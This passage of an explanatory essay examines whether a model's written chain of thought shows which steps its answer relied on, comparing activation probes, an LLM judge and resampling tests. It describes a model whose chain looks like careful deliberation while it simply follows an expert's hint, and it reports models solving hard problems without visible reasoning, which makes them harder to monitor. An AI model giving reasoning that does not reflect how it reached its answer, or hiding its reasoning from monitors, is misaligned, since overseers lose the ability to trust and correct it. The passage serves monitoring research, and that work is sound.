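A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared activations with the written chain as sources of information about which steps matter. They used five open models of up to 20 billion parameters and kept only problems that the models solved with a chain and usually failed without one.

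They determined which steps were important by removing steps from each chain one at a time, starting with those that seemed least important. They were looking for a small set of steps that still led the model to the right answer in at least four of five attempts, and that the model might plausibly have written. They tried three versions, ranking the steps by a measure of influence calculated inside the model, by Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgment, or at random.

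Using the internal measure to choose which steps to remove left between 18% and 31% of the steps, depending on the model and the problems. Using Gemini's rankings left 31% to 43%. Removing steps in random order left 22% to 33%, fewer than Gemini's rankings for every model on both sets of problems, although the random search took longer. On this task, the judge's rankings were a worse guide than a random order to which steps could be removed.

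Nikankin and colleagues then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell important steps from removable ones using the activations at each step. It was right at least 80% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify the steps from the text, was right at most 60% of the time.

The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while Gemini had none, and because those labels came from the search that used the internal measure. The comparison also excluded intermediate steps, which passed the first selection but which the search later removed. Excluding them probably made the task easier for both.

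Their results also suggest that the text contains more information than Gemini extracted. Probes worked well even when they used the activations of a model that hadn't written the steps. Such a model can only get its information from the problem and the text. Much of the evidence must therefore be in the text, and part of the difficulty is getting a prompted judge to use it.

The two tests measure different things, so this result need not conflict with the critics' poor results on right answers. The model needs many of its steps, but few of them suddenly change its chances of success. A probe's results also depend on what share of the steps are important. If only 2% were, a probe that correctly classified about 80% of both important and unimportant steps would be right about fewer than 8% of the steps it flagged as important.

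*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, comes closer to Du and colleagues' question. It reports that simple probes can predict how important each sentence is, as measured by resampling, with a tiny fraction of the compute that resampling requires.

### One text, two models

No judge, however good, can always tell from the text alone which steps the answer depended on. Suppose two models write the same chain about the lamps, word for word. One would have reached 85 in 99% of attempts whatever it wrote first. The other often applies the discount to the delivery charge as well, and it reached 85 only because it happened to write that the discount doesn't apply to delivery. The answer depended on that sentence only for the second model. A judge that sees only the text must give the same verdict on the sentence in both cases, so it will be wrong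 about one of them.

Telling the judge which model wrote the chain would help if the judge knew how that model usually behaves. Du and colleagues' prompt didn't name the model. The critics they trained could learn the model's habits from the training data, which may partly explain why those critics did better.

Sometimes the text alone is good evidence that a step influenced the answer. If a chain says that 20% of 100 is 25 and ends at 80 euros, the mistake almost certainly produced the answer, because 80 is exactly what follows from it and there is little other reason to reach that number. A correct answer doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because the model could have reached it in many ways. A high coverage score doesn't either, because it measures whether the needed reasoning is on the page, not whether the model used it.

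A chain can also read like careful deliberation when the outcome is nearly fixed. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, 100 stories whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, 15% did, and the model's answer matched the expert's 95% of the time. One of these responses went through the arguments for several paragraphs while the model's probability of giving the expert's answer stayed close to 100%.

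In other cases there is little text to judge. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so on problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with problems that take them about 6 minutes for earlier models.

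A developer who needs to know whether a step mattered has to run the model again. At 50 continuations per step, testing a 100-step chain takes about 5,000 continuations. A critic or probe can reduce that number by suggesting which steps to test first. Its mistakes only waste computation, unless it leaves out a step that mattered, which makes the result wrong. People outside the company that built the model often can't run these tests, because they need to restart the model from the middle of its own chain.
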